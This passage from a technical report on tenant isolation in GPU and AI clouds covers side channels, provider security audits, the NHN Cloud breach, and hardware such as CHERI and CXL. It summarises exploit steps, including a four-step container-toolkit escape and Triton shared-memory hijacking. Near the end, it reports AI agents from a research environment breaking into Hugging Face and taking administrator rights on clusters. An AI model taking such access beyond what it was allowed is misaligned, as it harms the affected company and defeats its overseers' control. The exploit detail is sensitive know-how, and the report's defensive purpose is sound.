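Dividing the counters would also reduce how much memory each tenant can track. One set covers 64 MB of main memory at a time, while the whole pool covers 512 MB. A program that reads widely across main memory might lose its counters before they reached 256, and its data would then stay in the slower memory. *PAGE404* proposes dividing the counters but does not measure this effect.

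Designers can also improve performance without adding a security partition between tenants. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024) found that competition for the undivided translation cache slows neighbouring instances. Its proposed redesign improved performance by 30.2% on average by making fuller use of each cache entry.

Tenants can avoid the counter leak on existing modules by keeping their data in GPU memory, but they then lose the automatic use of main memory, which may be why they chose a GH200. Keeping data in GPU memory also doesn't address delays in the shared driver.

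### A driver for each tenant

On machines that support them, MIG-backed virtual GPUs give each tenant a separate guest driver. To use them, the operator has to run a separate operating system for each tenant, as well as a hypervisor and the Virtual GPU Manager, which carry the risks h and m from the earlier calculation.

Separate drivers would remove one shared queue, but the host's Virtual GPU Manager still serves every tenant, and delays might appear there instead. *PAGE404* cites another 2026 study, *MIGraine*, which found leakage through page faults between MIG instances even when each tenant had a separate virtual GPU.

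Virtual machines that take turns on a whole GPU can also leak information to each other, even when they have separate guest drivers. Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, monitored the address-translation cache of an NVIDIA A10 shared this way. They identified, with up to 91% accuracy, which websites a neighbour was visiting, and they detected hidden opponents in a video game. NVIDIA decided that this was not a bug, though it said newer GPUs would isolate translations better. The attack did not involve MIG, but it shows that a separate driver does not protect a tenant when the shared hardware keeps traces of earlier work.

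### Adding noise

Noise can hide a signal on GPUs that are already in use. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that watches the translation cache and floods the cache when it detects an attack. The monitor disrupted their covert channel and did not slow a neighbour's training run, which took about 79 minutes with or without it. But it occupies one MIG instance and uses extra power. At the earlier price of $4 an hour for a GPU with seven instances, six paying tenants would each owe 67 cents an hour instead of 57.

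Tenants can similarly defend against the barrier attack by renting a second instance that issues barriers at random. A tenant with one small instance would then pay $1.14 an hour instead of 57 cents. Putting the extra barriers in the model's own code avoids the rent but can slow the model considerably. Combining many short launches into fewer long ones also weakens the signal, though it takes a lot of engineering, especially when the model depends on closed libraries.

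Moderate noise from other workloads only slows the attacker down. When Gu, Levine and colleagues ran two such workloads, each launching work 3,000 times a second, the capacity of their covert channel fell from 1,570 to 770 bits per second, so sending a megabyte would take almost three hours instead of 85 minutes.

### Placing only trusting tenants together

An operator can also leave the leaks open and keep potential attackers off the GPU. This works on existing hardware, protects against leaks nobody has discovered yet and does not slow anyone's programs. Departments of one company, for example, might share a GPU and accept that a colleague could learn which model they run.

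The cost depends on how much of a GPU each group of tenants uses. A company with seven small models can use all seven instances and pay 57 cents an hour for each. A customer with only two models must still pay for the whole GPU, which comes to $2 an hour per instance, or 3.5 times as much. For a cloud provider with many small, unrelated customers, paying for unused instances would remove most of the saving from partitioning.

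## Do breaches begin in the silicon, or in drivers and configuration?

The attacks in the last two sections were laboratory work by researchers who studied the hardware for months. Most of the failures found on commercial AI clouds in 2026 began instead with old software, a wrong setting or an access key with too many permissions, and nobody had to flip a bit or time a cache.

People in the industry draw opposite conclusions from this. Some think the hardware is adequate but operators misuse it. They argue that IOMMUs and virtual machines already exist, so operators should install updates and follow the manual. Others think hardware is inadequate if it separates tenants only when configured perfectly. Suppose each server has twelve settings that must be right, and an operator gets each one right 99% of the time. About 11% of the servers will still have at least one mistake, and an attacker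 may need only one. They think manufacturers should therefore ship hardware that is safe by default, rather than, for example, with the IOMMU switched off.

### SemiAnalysis's tests of 25 providers

The broadest evidence comes from SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, report extensive tests of 32 clusters at 25 providers between April and July 2026. (A neocloud is a newer cloud company that specialises in GPUs.)

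The testers worked from a customer's account. They compared the installed software with the oldest versions that contain all public security fixes, and they checked how the provider had configured the cluster. In some cases they also built a working attack. They looked only for flaws that were already public, some of which had been public for more than three years, and they say they discovered no new ones.

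| Boundary that failed | Cause | What the testers could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes cluster with several tenants | Old software, missing network rules, control software on public addresses | Another tenant's containers, where they could run code |
| Monitoring system | One key with access to every tenant's records | Logs and measurements from all tenants |
| Network between servers, at two providers | Wrong or missing security keys | The names of other machines, 532 entries in one case |
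| Container | Old NVIDIA software | Full control of the virtual machine underneath |

The Kubernetes failure was the most serious. The provider used vCluster, which gives each tenant what looks like a separate Kubernetes cluster, but it ran different tenants' containers on the same machines. Much of the software was more than two years out of date. Network rules did not block traffic between tenants, and the program that manages containers on each machine was open to the internet. Together these mistakes left three possible routes into another tenant's work. The testers built an attack for one of them in an afternoon and used it to run code in a second account they owned.

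One of the other tenants on those machines sold access to open models to the public. An attacker could have read the prompts of that tenant's customers and perhaps changed the answers. Nanos and colleagues warn that a coding agent that runs commands without asking might then run the attacker's commands on a customer's own computer.

The provider fixed the problem over a few months, mainly by upgrading vCluster. The company behind vCluster replied in *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) that the provider had ignored its documentation and explicit recommendations. This defence is fair, since vCluster also lets operators give each tenant separate machines.

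The monitoring failure affected more sensitive customers. The provider's dashboard was supposed to show each tenant only its own machines, but the key behind it could read every tenant's monitoring data. The tenants included banks, telecoms companies, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The testers saw GPU use, project names, firewall measurements, and request counts and response times from vLLM. They do not report seeing prompts. Researchers in the previous section needed precise timing measurements to learn a little about a neighbour's model, but anyone with this key could read similar information directly. The provider fixed the flaw within a week.

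SemiAnalysis does not name any provider where one tenant could reach another, and it names Microsoft's Azure only for running an outdated NVIDIA driver. The article describes code execution between tenants at one provider but does not report how many of the 25 providers failed each check. Even if the 25 were a random sample, one failure would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between 0.1% and 20%. The testers also list escapes from virtual machines among their findings, but the only escape they explain in detail did not get beyond the virtual machine.

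SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in striking results. It sells research to subscribers and, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*, grades providers from Platinum to Underperforming. The article also previews the next set of grades. Still, the testers say they verified each repair or received written confirmation of it.

The sample could be biased in either direction. Providers knew their grades depended on these clusters, so ordinary customers may get worse ones. But one provider said a network key was missing because it had rushed the machines to the testers before they were ready.

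Slow updates seem to be a general problem. Only a handful of the providers automatically monitored security notices, and most of the others updated their software monthly or less often.

### Management controllers and network cards

Nanos and colleagues also found that some providers left the networks for their servers' baseboard management controllers open to tenants. A baseboard management controller is a separate chip that lets the operator restart or reinstall a server remotely, even when its main operating system is off. The researchers could see information about other customers through these networks. An attacker who could log in to a controller could do far more, such as restart or reinstall the server.

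NVIDIA's BlueField network card contains another such computer, with its own Arm processor, memory and copy of Linux. Cloud providers use it to run firewalls and keep tenants' networks apart. The card's default configuration treats the server's administrator as trusted, with access to the card's processor through an interface called RShim. But a tenant who rents a whole server is usually its administrator, and so gets this access even though the provider wants to confine them.

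The testers checked for this interface at only a few providers and found at least one server where it was open. They do not report an attack through it. In principle, a tenant could use it to install a new operating system on the card or change the network rules meant to confine that tenant. The card has its own storage, so these changes would remain after the server was reinstalled, and the next tenant would inherit them.

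NVIDIA offers a "zero-trust" mode that closes the interface. The testers recommend using it and rewriting the card's software and firmware between tenants. This case is the best support for blaming the hardware's design. The protection is available, but an operator who rents out whole servers has to know that the default setting is wrong for that business.

### An escape through NVIDIA's container toolkit

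NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives containers access to GPUs. In July 2025 NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw that let a container take over the system running it. RedGem's *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* gives its severity as 9.0 out of 10. The attack takes four steps:

1. The attacker builds a container image with a malicious library and a setting that tells Linux to load that library into other programs.
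2. The provider starts the container. Before anything inside it runs, the toolkit starts a helper program outside the container with root rights.
3. The helper inherits the setting from the image and loads the malicious library.
4. The library now runs as root outside the container.

NVIDIA fixed this flaw in version 1.17.8 by no longer passing the image's settings to the helper. BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA reports container escape vulnerabilities in Container Toolkit* points out that an attacker can exploit the flaw wherever users may load images of their choice, which is a normal service for a GPU cloud.

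About a year later, the attack still worked at several of the providers SemiAnalysis tested. Those providers ran containers inside virtual machines, so the testers gained control of a virtual machine. They did not try to go further. If the containers had run directly on the host, the same attack would have given them control of the host.

The helper program failed first, and the boundary between the container and the host system did not hold. The processor, the IOMMU and the GPU all worked correctly, and no memory error occurred.

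### The NHN Cloud breach

NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud companies, runs the country's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. On 6 December 2026 it announced that intruders had broken in. According to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026), the company said the intruders had exploited flaws in NVIDIA GPU drivers to enter containers. NHN Cloud also found malicious code on hypervisors and signs that some customers' virtual machines had communicated with outside addresses.

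钛媒体's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞* dates the first known attempt to about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. NHN Cloud confirmed the breach six days later. It blocked the attackers' addresses, isolated the machines they had used, and revoked access rights that it believed had leaked. It also shut off the API of a compromised management tool until 7 December.

The company at first said it had not confirmed any leak of personal data. On 8 December NHN Payco, a payment company in the same group, announced a leak that affected about 5.7 million users and 360,000 merchants. 김 (2026), in *NHN클라우드 해킹에 간편결제 '페이코'도 털렸다, 악성 프로그램 공격에 570만 명 개인정보 유출*, notes the contrast between the two statements.

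*NHN클라우드 해킹에…고객사 ‘연쇄 경고등’* (차, 2026) reports that NHN Cloud found the breach had spread from Gwangju to a second data centre in Pangyo, and that this led to the leak. The stolen data included names, phone numbers, bank account numbers and some national identity numbers. Payco said it had encrypted the key information and that the decryption keys were safe, according to The Korea Times' *Personal info of some 5.7 mil. digital wallet service users breached in cyberattack* (2026).

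Many technical details are still missing. According to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026), NHN Cloud has not identified the flaw or the driver version, or explained how the attackers moved from a container to the hypervisors. 东方财富网's *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口 韩国云厂商称数据中心遭网络攻击* (2026) reports that the attackers entered the containers first and then the hypervisor, while 钛媒体 mentions only the hypervisor. Nobody has explained how they reached Pangyo either. 차 mentions a suggestion that the attackers used ARTEX, an AI tool for testing security, but NHN Cloud has not confirmed it.

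The driver may not have been the first thing to fail. An attacker can usually exploit a driver flaw only from a program already running on the machine, as with the flaw described in the first section, so the attackers may have started with an ordinary customer account, a stolen password or some other weakness. However they started, neither a container nor a driver flaw should have given anyone access to a hypervisor.

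The missing details also matter for the dispute about blame. NVIDIA disclosed five serious driver flaws on 30 September, two months before the attack. If the attackers used one of those, prompt updates might have stopped them. If they used a flaw NVIDIA had not yet fixed, NHN Cloud could not have patched it and would have needed another barrier behind the driver.

NHN Cloud's security budget, the focus of Korean press coverage, is weak evidence that neglect caused the breach. 차 reports that security spending fell from 4.5% of revenue in 2023 to 3.01% in 2025, but revenue grew by 52.8%, which implies that the amount spent rose slightly, from about 6.4 to 6.5 billion won. The share was still higher than at the two main Korean competitors, and the number of security staff fell only from 38.8 to 37.8.

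### A flaw in a model server

An attacker can also start with the model server, which has to accept requests from strangers. In August 2025 NVIDIA disclosed several flaws in Triton, its open-source model server. The Hacker News describes one, CVE-2025-23334, as an out-of-bounds read in the Python backend, which runs models written in Python. The flaw's severity score was only 5.9 out of 10.

The security company Wiz found flaws in Triton that an attacker could combine to take over the server without logging in. A very large request caused an error, and the error message included the name of a private block of memory that the server's processes used to communicate. Triton let callers register shared memory by name but did not check that the memory belonged to them. The attacker could then register the private block, read and change the messages in it, and eventually run code.

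The Python backend failed first, by not keeping a caller's data separate from the server's internal memory. An attacker who crossed that boundary could reach the model weights and every tenant's prompts.

TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's software for running language models, has had problems like Triton's. Eventus Security's *NVIDIA vGPU Vulnerability Triggers Hypervisor Escape* describes flaws in versions before 1.2.1 that could let attackers run code on the server and tamper with model data.

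### Which compartments would have reduced the damage?

Three of the measures from earlier sections might have helped: a separate kernel for each tenant, a GPU driver outside the kernel, and capability bounds.

| Case | Separate kernel | Driver outside the kernel | Capability bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Kubernetes cluster | Partly | No | No |
| Container toolkit | Yes | No | No |
| NHN Cloud | Unclear | Possibly | Only if the flaw was a memory error |
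| Triton | Only for tenants on other model servers | No | Partly |

A separate kernel helps in the most cases, and the toolkit tests show that it works in practice. It would have done less for the Kubernetes cluster. Even if each tenant had its own virtual machine, an attacker on the internet might have reached the container-management program inside it. Operators also need to block that access.

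NHN Cloud's customers already had virtual machines, but the attackers reached the hypervisor beneath them. It is unclear whether the containers ran inside virtual machines or directly on the host. If they ran on the host, moving them into virtual machines would have added another barrier.

Virtual machine isolation can fail too. VulDB's *CVE-2026-24201 in Virtual GPU Manager* (2026) records a memory flaw in this NVIDIA host software. Nanos and colleagues consider virtual machines safer than containers but advise against relying on them alone.

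Moving the driver out of the kernel is a narrower remedy. The security company LevelBlue notes that a missing check in a GPU driver can expose the host's kernel directly. If the driver had run in its own process, as in the Morello experiment by Metzger and colleagues, the NHN Cloud attackers might have gained control of it without gaining the kernel's privileges. Moving the driver would not have affected the other three cases, which did not involve it.

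Capability bounds would have stopped Triton's out-of-bounds read. They would not have supplied the missing ownership check, but a more thorough redesign could have done so by requiring callers to present a capability to use shared memory. Knowing the memory's name would then not have been enough to gain access. In the toolkit case, bounds would have changed nothing because the helper used only valid pointers, and the helper needed fewer rights instead.

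None of the three would have fixed the monitoring key or the compromised management tool, which gave access that the system treated as legitimate. If an attacker has a yearly probability k of getting a key that opens the whole illustrative server, the expected loss rises by 8k in every design. With k at 1%, an invented figure, the extra loss is 0.08 tenants a year, more than the 0.05 from model servers and drivers when each tenant has a whole accelerator. Such keys often open many servers, so one theft could affect hundreds of tenants.

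Most operators would probably prevent more harm by installing updates promptly, giving each tenant its own virtual machine and protecting their management tools well than by adopting new processors. But manufacturers share the blame where their defaults are unsafe, and better defaults would help even operators who don't read the documentation.

### Attacks that these cases would miss

Four cases are too few to estimate how often breaches begin in each part of a system, and the way they were found skews the sample towards software. SemiAnalysis looked only for known flaws and bad settings, so its tests could not have found a new weakness in a chip. The toolkit and Triton flaws are software errors by definition. Only NHN Cloud is known to have suffered a real intrusion; in the other cases, researchers showed what an attacker could do.

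Another real intrusion began in software. Nanos and colleagues describe how AI agents from OpenAI's research environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. The agents uploaded files that caused a data-processing service to reveal passwords and then run the agents' code. Within days they had administrator rights on several Kubernetes clusters. Hugging Face had no rule on those clusters to reject containers that requested special rights on the host.

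Attackers have little reason to attempt a difficult hardware attack while methods like these work. Hardware attacks could therefore become more common as operators fix the easy mistakes.

Hardware attacks are much harder to notice. A side channel breaks no access rule, so it may leave nothing in the logs, and someone who records signals on a memory bus may change nothing on the server. Security Arsenal, a security company, says that most monitoring tools cannot see operations in GPU memory. In a Rowhammer attack, those tools would show only the effects, such as driver errors or a user who suddenly has administrator rights, and an investigator could easily mistake these for signs of an ordinary driver flaw.

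Suppose investigators recognise only 5% of hardware attacks, again an invented figure. Even after ten attacks, there would be a 60% chance that investigators had recognised none of them.

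## What a least-privilege serving design needs and what current silicon provides

A model server that gave every component only the rights it needs would depend on seven things from its hardware:

1. Grants smaller than a page, so that a tokenizer or an accelerator task can reach one request's buffer without its neighbours.
2. A separate device context for each process, so that two processes on one accelerator have different address mappings.
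3. Privilege levels inside the accelerator, so that a program that takes over part of the chip cannot edit the chip's page tables.
4. Control of traffic between accelerators, which often exchange data without involving the host's CPU.
5. Fast revocation, so that a component loses access to memory before another tenant gets it.
6. Separation of shared hardware state, such as caches and counters, which can leak information through timing.
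7. Reset of one compartment alone, so that a fault in one tenant's work does not interrupt the rest.

The table shows how far hardware meets these needs in late 2026. "Shipping" means customers can buy hardware that meets the need, "partial" means products meet it with known gaps, "prototype" means only research hardware or simulations meet it, and "absent" means nobody has shown anything that meets it.

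| Need | Status | Product or study | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants smaller than a page | Prototype | Morello for CPUs, CapChecker for small accelerators | No server product |
| Separate device context | Shipping | GPU address spaces on NVIDIA GPUs, PASID for main memory | Tenants in one process share a context |
| Privilege levels in the accelerator | Partial | NVIDIA GPUs reserve page tables for the driver | GPUBreach got around this |
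| Control of traffic between accelerators | Partial | Partitions on NVLink, InfiniBand and Slingshot | No standard barrier between devices in CXL 3.0 |
| Fast revocation | Partial | IOMMUs in strict mode | Slow when mappings change often |
| Separation of shared state | Partial | MIG's divided caches and memory controllers | Shared counters on Grace Hopper |
| Reset of one compartment | Partial | MIG after a contained memory error | Other errors require a reset of the whole GPU |

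None of the seven is absent, but no machine on sale has them all.

NVIDIA's GPUs have roughly two levels of privilege, a lower one for ordinary programs and a higher one for the kernel-mode driver and the management firmware. GPUBreach gave an ordinary program the driver's access to GPU memory. An intermediate level would limit the damage, because the code that schedules work could run without permission to edit page tables. Metzger and colleagues made a similar division on the CPU by removing the Mali driver's control over page tables.

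Revocation works today but may be too slow for a server that reassigns memory constantly. Suppose a server keeps some cached results in main memory and maps each block of 16 tokens separately. When an 8,000-token conversation ends, the server has to revoke 500 blocks. At the delays Rajapaksha and colleagues measured for strict mode, this takes about 0.55 milliseconds on the Intel server and 1.25 on the AMD server. One step of generation took 4.5 milliseconds in the vLLM test described earlier, so the delay is 12% to 28% of a step. The system could instead clear the IOMMU's whole translation cache, but then every other device behind that IOMMU would have to look up its translations again.

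### Process labels on DMA requests

A basic IOMMU chooses a page table based on which device sent the request. If two processes share an accelerator, the IOMMU cannot distinguish their requests, so work submitted by one process may reach main-memory buffers that the driver mapped for the other.

PCI Express lets a device attach a process address space identifier (PASID) to each request. The IOMMU uses both the device and the PASID to choose the page table. A PASID has 20 bits, enough for about a million processes per device.

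Suppose process A has PASID 5 and process B has PASID 6, and both use the device address 0x10000. When a request arrives with PASID 5, the IOMMU looks up the address in A's table and finds A's buffer. With PASID 6, the same address leads to B's buffer. If the accelerator sends a request with PASID 7, which the operating system has not assigned, the IOMMU blocks it.

Linux also uses PASIDs for shared virtual addressing, in which the IOMMU reads the same page tables as the CPU. A program can then pass the accelerator an ordinary pointer without the driver having to map each buffer first. This conflicts with least privilege because the accelerator can reach everything the process can. In a front end, that would include every tenant's prompts.

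A more basic weakness of PASIDs is that the accelerator attaches them itself, and the IOMMU cannot check which process caused a request. An attacker who controls the accelerator's firmware could probably use the PASID of any process using that accelerator. With passthrough, a second layer of translation limits the damage. The tenant's operating system manages the tables for each process, and the hypervisor's tables confine all of the tenant's processes to that tenant's memory. The attacker could then pass off one of the tenant's processes as another, but could not reach another tenant's memory.

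PASIDs also cannot separate tenants in the same batch. A vLLM worker is one process, so all its memory requests carry the same PASID, regardless of which tenant's prompt is being processed.

### Transfers that may never reach the IOMMU

Accelerators increasingly exchange data directly with other devices. *How Flexible is CXL's Memory Protection?*, by Stark, Markettos and Moore, lists NVIDIA features that let a GPU read from storage drives, share memory with other GPUs and expose its memory to network adapters. Each feature avoids a copy through main memory, but the data may also bypass the IOMMU.

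The IOMMU normally sits where the PCI Express tree meets the CPU, but two accelerators may share a switch further down the tree. Suppose tenant B's accelerator has memory at bus addresses from 0x90000000, and tenant A's accelerator sends a write to 0x90001000. A simple switch matches the address to B's accelerator and forwards the write straight there. The write never reaches the IOMMU, so the IOMMU can't check it against A's page table.

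Access Control Services (ACS), an optional part of PCI Express, makes the switch send such requests up to the IOMMU first. The IOMMU finds no entry for B's memory in A's table and blocks the write. But permitted transfers also have to travel up to the CPU and back down. If four accelerators share one link to the CPU and all exchange data at once, each gets about a quarter of that link's bandwidth.

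Operators who give a whole server to one tenant sometimes turn ACS off to avoid this, which is reasonable until they divide the server between tenants. If they leave ACS off after that, Linux offers some protection by putting accelerators behind a switch without ACS into one IOMMU group. VFIO will not assign devices in the same group to different owners unless the operator has patched the kernel to ignore the grouping.

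Another ACS setting lets the switch directly forward requests whose addresses the IOMMU has already translated. This recovers most of the speed, but it relies on the device to mark its requests correctly, as do the translation services described in the section on IOMMUs.

### Partitions and keys between servers

NVLink connects GPUs without using PCI Express, so neither ACS nor the host's IOMMU checks its traffic. On NVIDIA's larger servers, Fabric Manager can divide the GPUs into partitions and configure the NVLink switches so that GPUs in different partitions cannot reach each other. The smallest possible partition is one whole GPU. In confidential mode, newer GPUs also encrypt NVLink traffic, which stops anyone who intercepts it from reading it but does not restrict which GPUs can communicate.

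Many AI clusters connect their servers with InfiniBand, a network built for remote direct memory access (RDMA). With RDMA, a network adapter reads or writes another machine's memory without that machine's CPU handling the transfer. Every ordinary InfiniBand packet carries a 16-bit partition key. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the remaining bit shows whether the sender is a full or limited member. Limited members can communicate with full members but not with each other, so an operator can let all tenants reach a storage server without letting them reach each other's machines. The receiving adapter drops packets whose key does not match its table, and switches can enforce the same rule.

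A second kind of key protects memory. To read a remote buffer, a program must present the key that the buffer's owner received when registering it. A third kind protects the network's configuration, because an attacker who could rewrite the partition tables would not need to guess any key. These protections work only if the operator sets them up, and two of the providers that SemiAnalysis tested had not done so properly.

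Slingshot, HPE's network for supercomputers, uses virtual network identifiers (VNIs). Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, describe how it works on Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer with Grace Hopper modules:

1. A privileged service on each machine, such as the job scheduler, records which users may use RDMA and with which VNIs.
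2. When a program opens an RDMA connection, it has to name one of these records and a VNI. The attempt fails if the record does not cover that program.
3. The network adapter labels every outgoing packet with the VNI.
4. If enforcement is on, the switches deliver a packet only to machines in the same virtual network.
5. The receiving adapter checks the VNI again before it delivers the data.

This works well for ordinary supercomputer jobs but not for containers. RDMA bypasses the kernel's networking code, so Kubernetes network rules for containers do not affect it. In an unmodified system, containers on the same machine share the adapter and cannot have separate records. The records can identify users by ID, but a container may be able to change its internal user IDs.

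Watson and colleagues therefore adopted modified versions of the Slingshot driver and two libraries, which tie each record to the container's network namespace, an identifier that software inside the container cannot change. They used these to host models with vLLM across several machines, partly for researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. Their setup had only the simpler of two ways to assign VNIs, which gives each job its own. The other would let selected jobs share a VNI, which a tenant might want if one job prepares data for another. Slingshot's silicon can separate tenants, but operators who use containers still need patched software, which the Bristol team would like to simplify and have a wider community maintain.

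### Memory protection in CXL

Compute Express Link (CXL) runs over the same physical connections as PCI Express and lets processors and devices cache each other's memory. Version 3.0, released in August 2022, also allows many hosts and accelerators to share a large pool of memory. An AI operator might use such a pool for KV caches that do not fit in the accelerators' own memory.

Stark and colleagues find its protection too coarse for tenants who distrust each other. A memory device that connects to several hosts can give each one at most 16 regions. In the larger shared pools, each host or accelerator gets at most eight. An operator can hide parts of a region, but each hidden part must be at least 64 MB, which would hold more than 130,000 of the 512-byte requests in the tokenizer example.

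The regions also belong to a whole host or accelerator. Giving each of eight tenants on one accelerator its own region does not separate them, because all their requests reach the memory pool as requests from the accelerator. Stark and colleagues point out that the CXL 3.0 specification does not cover virtualisation. It also does not define how software should request a region change from the central fabric manager, so there is no standard way to revoke access quickly.

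CXL 3.0 also allows accelerators to read each other's memory directly, with no standard check on those accesses. An operator can use ACS to prevent two devices from communicating, but that is little help if they need to share one buffer and keep the rest of their memory private. Later versions of CXL may have closed some of these gaps. For example, version 3.1 added support for confidential virtual machines.

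The proposed remedy is a capability that the memory device itself can verify. CHERI's validity tags would not be enough, because a malicious device could set its own tags. Stark and colleagues suggest adapting macaroons, a kind of signed token from web services. The memory device would start with a secret key:

**signature₀ = hash(secret key, name of the memory region)**

**signature₁ = hash(signature₀, first restriction)**

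Each further restriction would go into another hash. A model server could take a token for a 10 GB region, restrict it to a specific 64 KB, and pass the new token and signature₁ to an accelerator. The accelerator could restrict the token further, but it could not remove the 64 KB limit because it cannot compute signature₀ from signature₁. The memory device, which holds the secret key, would recompute the signatures and reject a forgery. Changing the secret key would revoke every token derived from it.

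Nobody has yet built such tokens into low-level hardware. Computing several hashes for every memory access would probably be much too slow, so a real design would have to cache the tokens it had already checked, which would bring back some of the difficulty of revocation.

### Can an operator buy CHERI hardware?

No company appears to sell a server-class CHERI processor or a CHERI accelerator in late 2026. The closest to a server processor is still Morello, from 2022. LWN describes it as a research project that added CHERI to one of Arm's Neoverse server processors in about a year. The CHERI Alliance's *Recent advances in CHERI enhancing stability, maturity, and accessibility* stresses that Morello was never a commercial product. Many companies that tried it commented on the stability of the hardware, the operating system and the tools.

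New silicon arrived this year, but for much smaller machines. In March, CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) announced ICENI, the first chip with CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for embedded devices. It runs at up to 250 MHz. The announcement's author co-founded SCI Semiconductor, which makes the chip. In November, Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) still described the company as developing its ICENI microcontrollers and processors. Such a chip could not run a model server, but it might be useful as a small controller that checks a server's firmware at start-up. The University of Cambridge lists a May 2026 Microsoft article about Microsoft's use of the same processor core.

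Codasip's X730, a 64-bit CHERI processor core for full operating systems, is closer to what a model server needs. According to the CHERI Alliance's *Codasip Powers UK Digital Security by Design Innovation Contracts with CHERI Technology*, developers can use it on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip that imitates the finished processor at lower speed. A chip maker can license the design from Codasip, but would then have to build a server processor around it. Harold reports in *Codasip bets the company on secure compute* that Codasip announced in April the sale of its low-end processor business to concentrate on CHERI.

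Only research designs exist for accelerators. GPUs depend on managing memory while they run, but Cheng (2026) still listed support for this in accelerators as future work in an April talk on the CapChecker, *Towards Heterogeneous CHERI Compartmentalization*.

CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) confirms that most users are still evaluating CHERI or running early pilots, and that hardware is maturing more slowly than software. The obstacles it lists include scarce production silicon, fragmented tools, missing certification, incomplete standards and weak commercial demand. The alliance promotes CHERI, so it has no reason to exaggerate these problems. Finney (2026), in *CHERI Adoption Programme*, an interim presentation from the same study, puts silicon first among the obstacles and mentions chips that can run Linux, which a model server would need.

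The UK government's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024) found that hardware makers will not build CHERI chips until there is software for them, and developers will not write that software until the chips exist. It predicted that adoption would start with embedded devices because their processors are cheaper and they often run less old code. It also found that CHERI's protection against memory errors was more mature than its compartments. An early CHERI server might therefore catch buffer overflows well before its software could isolate tenants.

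Large companies also object to the cost. In *Progress of CHERI*, Robert Watson (2025), who leads the project at Cambridge, says he has often heard that 2 to 5% more overhead, for example in memory traffic, would use too much energy across whole data centres. He replies that the problem is now incentives, no longer technology. His reply is persuasive about the overhead. Memory accounts for only part of a server's power, so 5% more memory traffic should raise the total by less than 5%, and operators already accept a loss of about 3% for confidential computing on eight GPUs. But someone still has to pay to design a new server chip and port software to it before the first sale.

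### The UK's call for information

Governments could supply some of the missing demand. In *Secure AI infrastructure* (29 January 2026), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre asked companies and researchers how to protect AI data centres. They asked which defences were ready, how much each would slow a system, and which ones operators could add to existing machines.

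The call lists eight possible research areas. Three correspond closely to the needs in the table or to the encrypted design:

- Monitoring of the fast links between accelerators, servers and storage, to detect intruders who move between machines or copy data out.
- Confidential computing with stronger assurance and better resistance to side channels.
- Attestation that covers hardware, firmware, software, model weights and the components of AI agents.

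The other five are controlled connections between systems with different levels of trust, limits on copying weights, advanced cryptography, better records of what whole AI systems are doing, and defences against attackers who extract a model by querying it. The list does not include grants smaller than a page or a way to reset a single compartment. The call does not mention CHERI and is mainly about the theft of weights and sensitive data.

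Responses were due by 28 February. The Confidential Computing Consortium published its response, but the government said only that it "may" release a short summary. The government's page for the call listed no update as of May, and no summary or pilot results appear to have followed.

The government announced money for related work in June, though it did not present this as a result of the call. The *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) includes £18 million, about 1.6% of its £1.1 billion total, for research and development in hardware security. It lists memory security as one of the areas and names CHERI as a British strength. The plan's purchasing budget may matter more, because a requirement to separate tenants in hardware would give chip makers a customer for that feature. The plan sets aside £400 million for specialised chips in a new public supercomputer and says that public buyers can set expectations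 for security, but it describes the first £150 million only as a commitment to buy fast chips for inference.

### The eight-tenant server in all four designs

Operators have to choose among the designs they can build now, and the illustrative server helps to compare them. This version counts how many of the eight tenants an attacker could expose, and how many would lose service, when one component fails. It rests on these assumptions:

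- Each tenant's model fits in half an accelerator, so four accelerators are enough when tenants share.
- All eight tenants use one host. The front end and the management systems are elsewhere.
- A compromised component exposes everything it can normally reach and can stop everything it controls.
- The attacker does not use a second flaw to go further. The IOMMU is on, and the operator can reset each accelerator separately.
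- The encryption works, and nobody tampers with the hardware.
- Side channels do not count as exposure.

In the first three designs, each tenant has a separate model server. The capability design keeps the original arrangement of one model server per accelerator, each serving two tenants. It puts the tokenizer in a compartment that the operator can restart separately. One driver, in a compartment outside the kernel, controls all four accelerators.

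Each pair of numbers gives the tenants exposed, then the tenants interrupted:

| Design | Accelerators | Model server fails | Driver fails | Accelerator fails | Hypervisor or host kernel fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original shared server | 4 | 2 / 2 | 8 / 8 | 2 / 2 | 8 / 8 |
| Virtual machine and whole accelerator | 8 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 8 / 8 |
| MIG with containers | 4 | 1 / 1 | 8 / 8 | 2 / 2 | 8 / 8 |
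| MIG with virtual machines | 4 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 8 / 8 |
| Encrypted environment and whole accelerator | 8 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 8 |
| Capability compartments | 4 | 1 / 1 in the tokenizer, 2 / 2 elsewhere | 8 / 8 | 2 / 2 | 8 / 8 |

By these counts, MIG with virtual machines seems to offer the best tradeoff, since it needs half as many accelerators as passthrough and does worse only when an accelerator fails. But the last column also has to include NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager, which controls every shared GPU from the host. This design therefore has more code whose failure would affect all eight tenants, and the counts don't measure how likely such a failure is.

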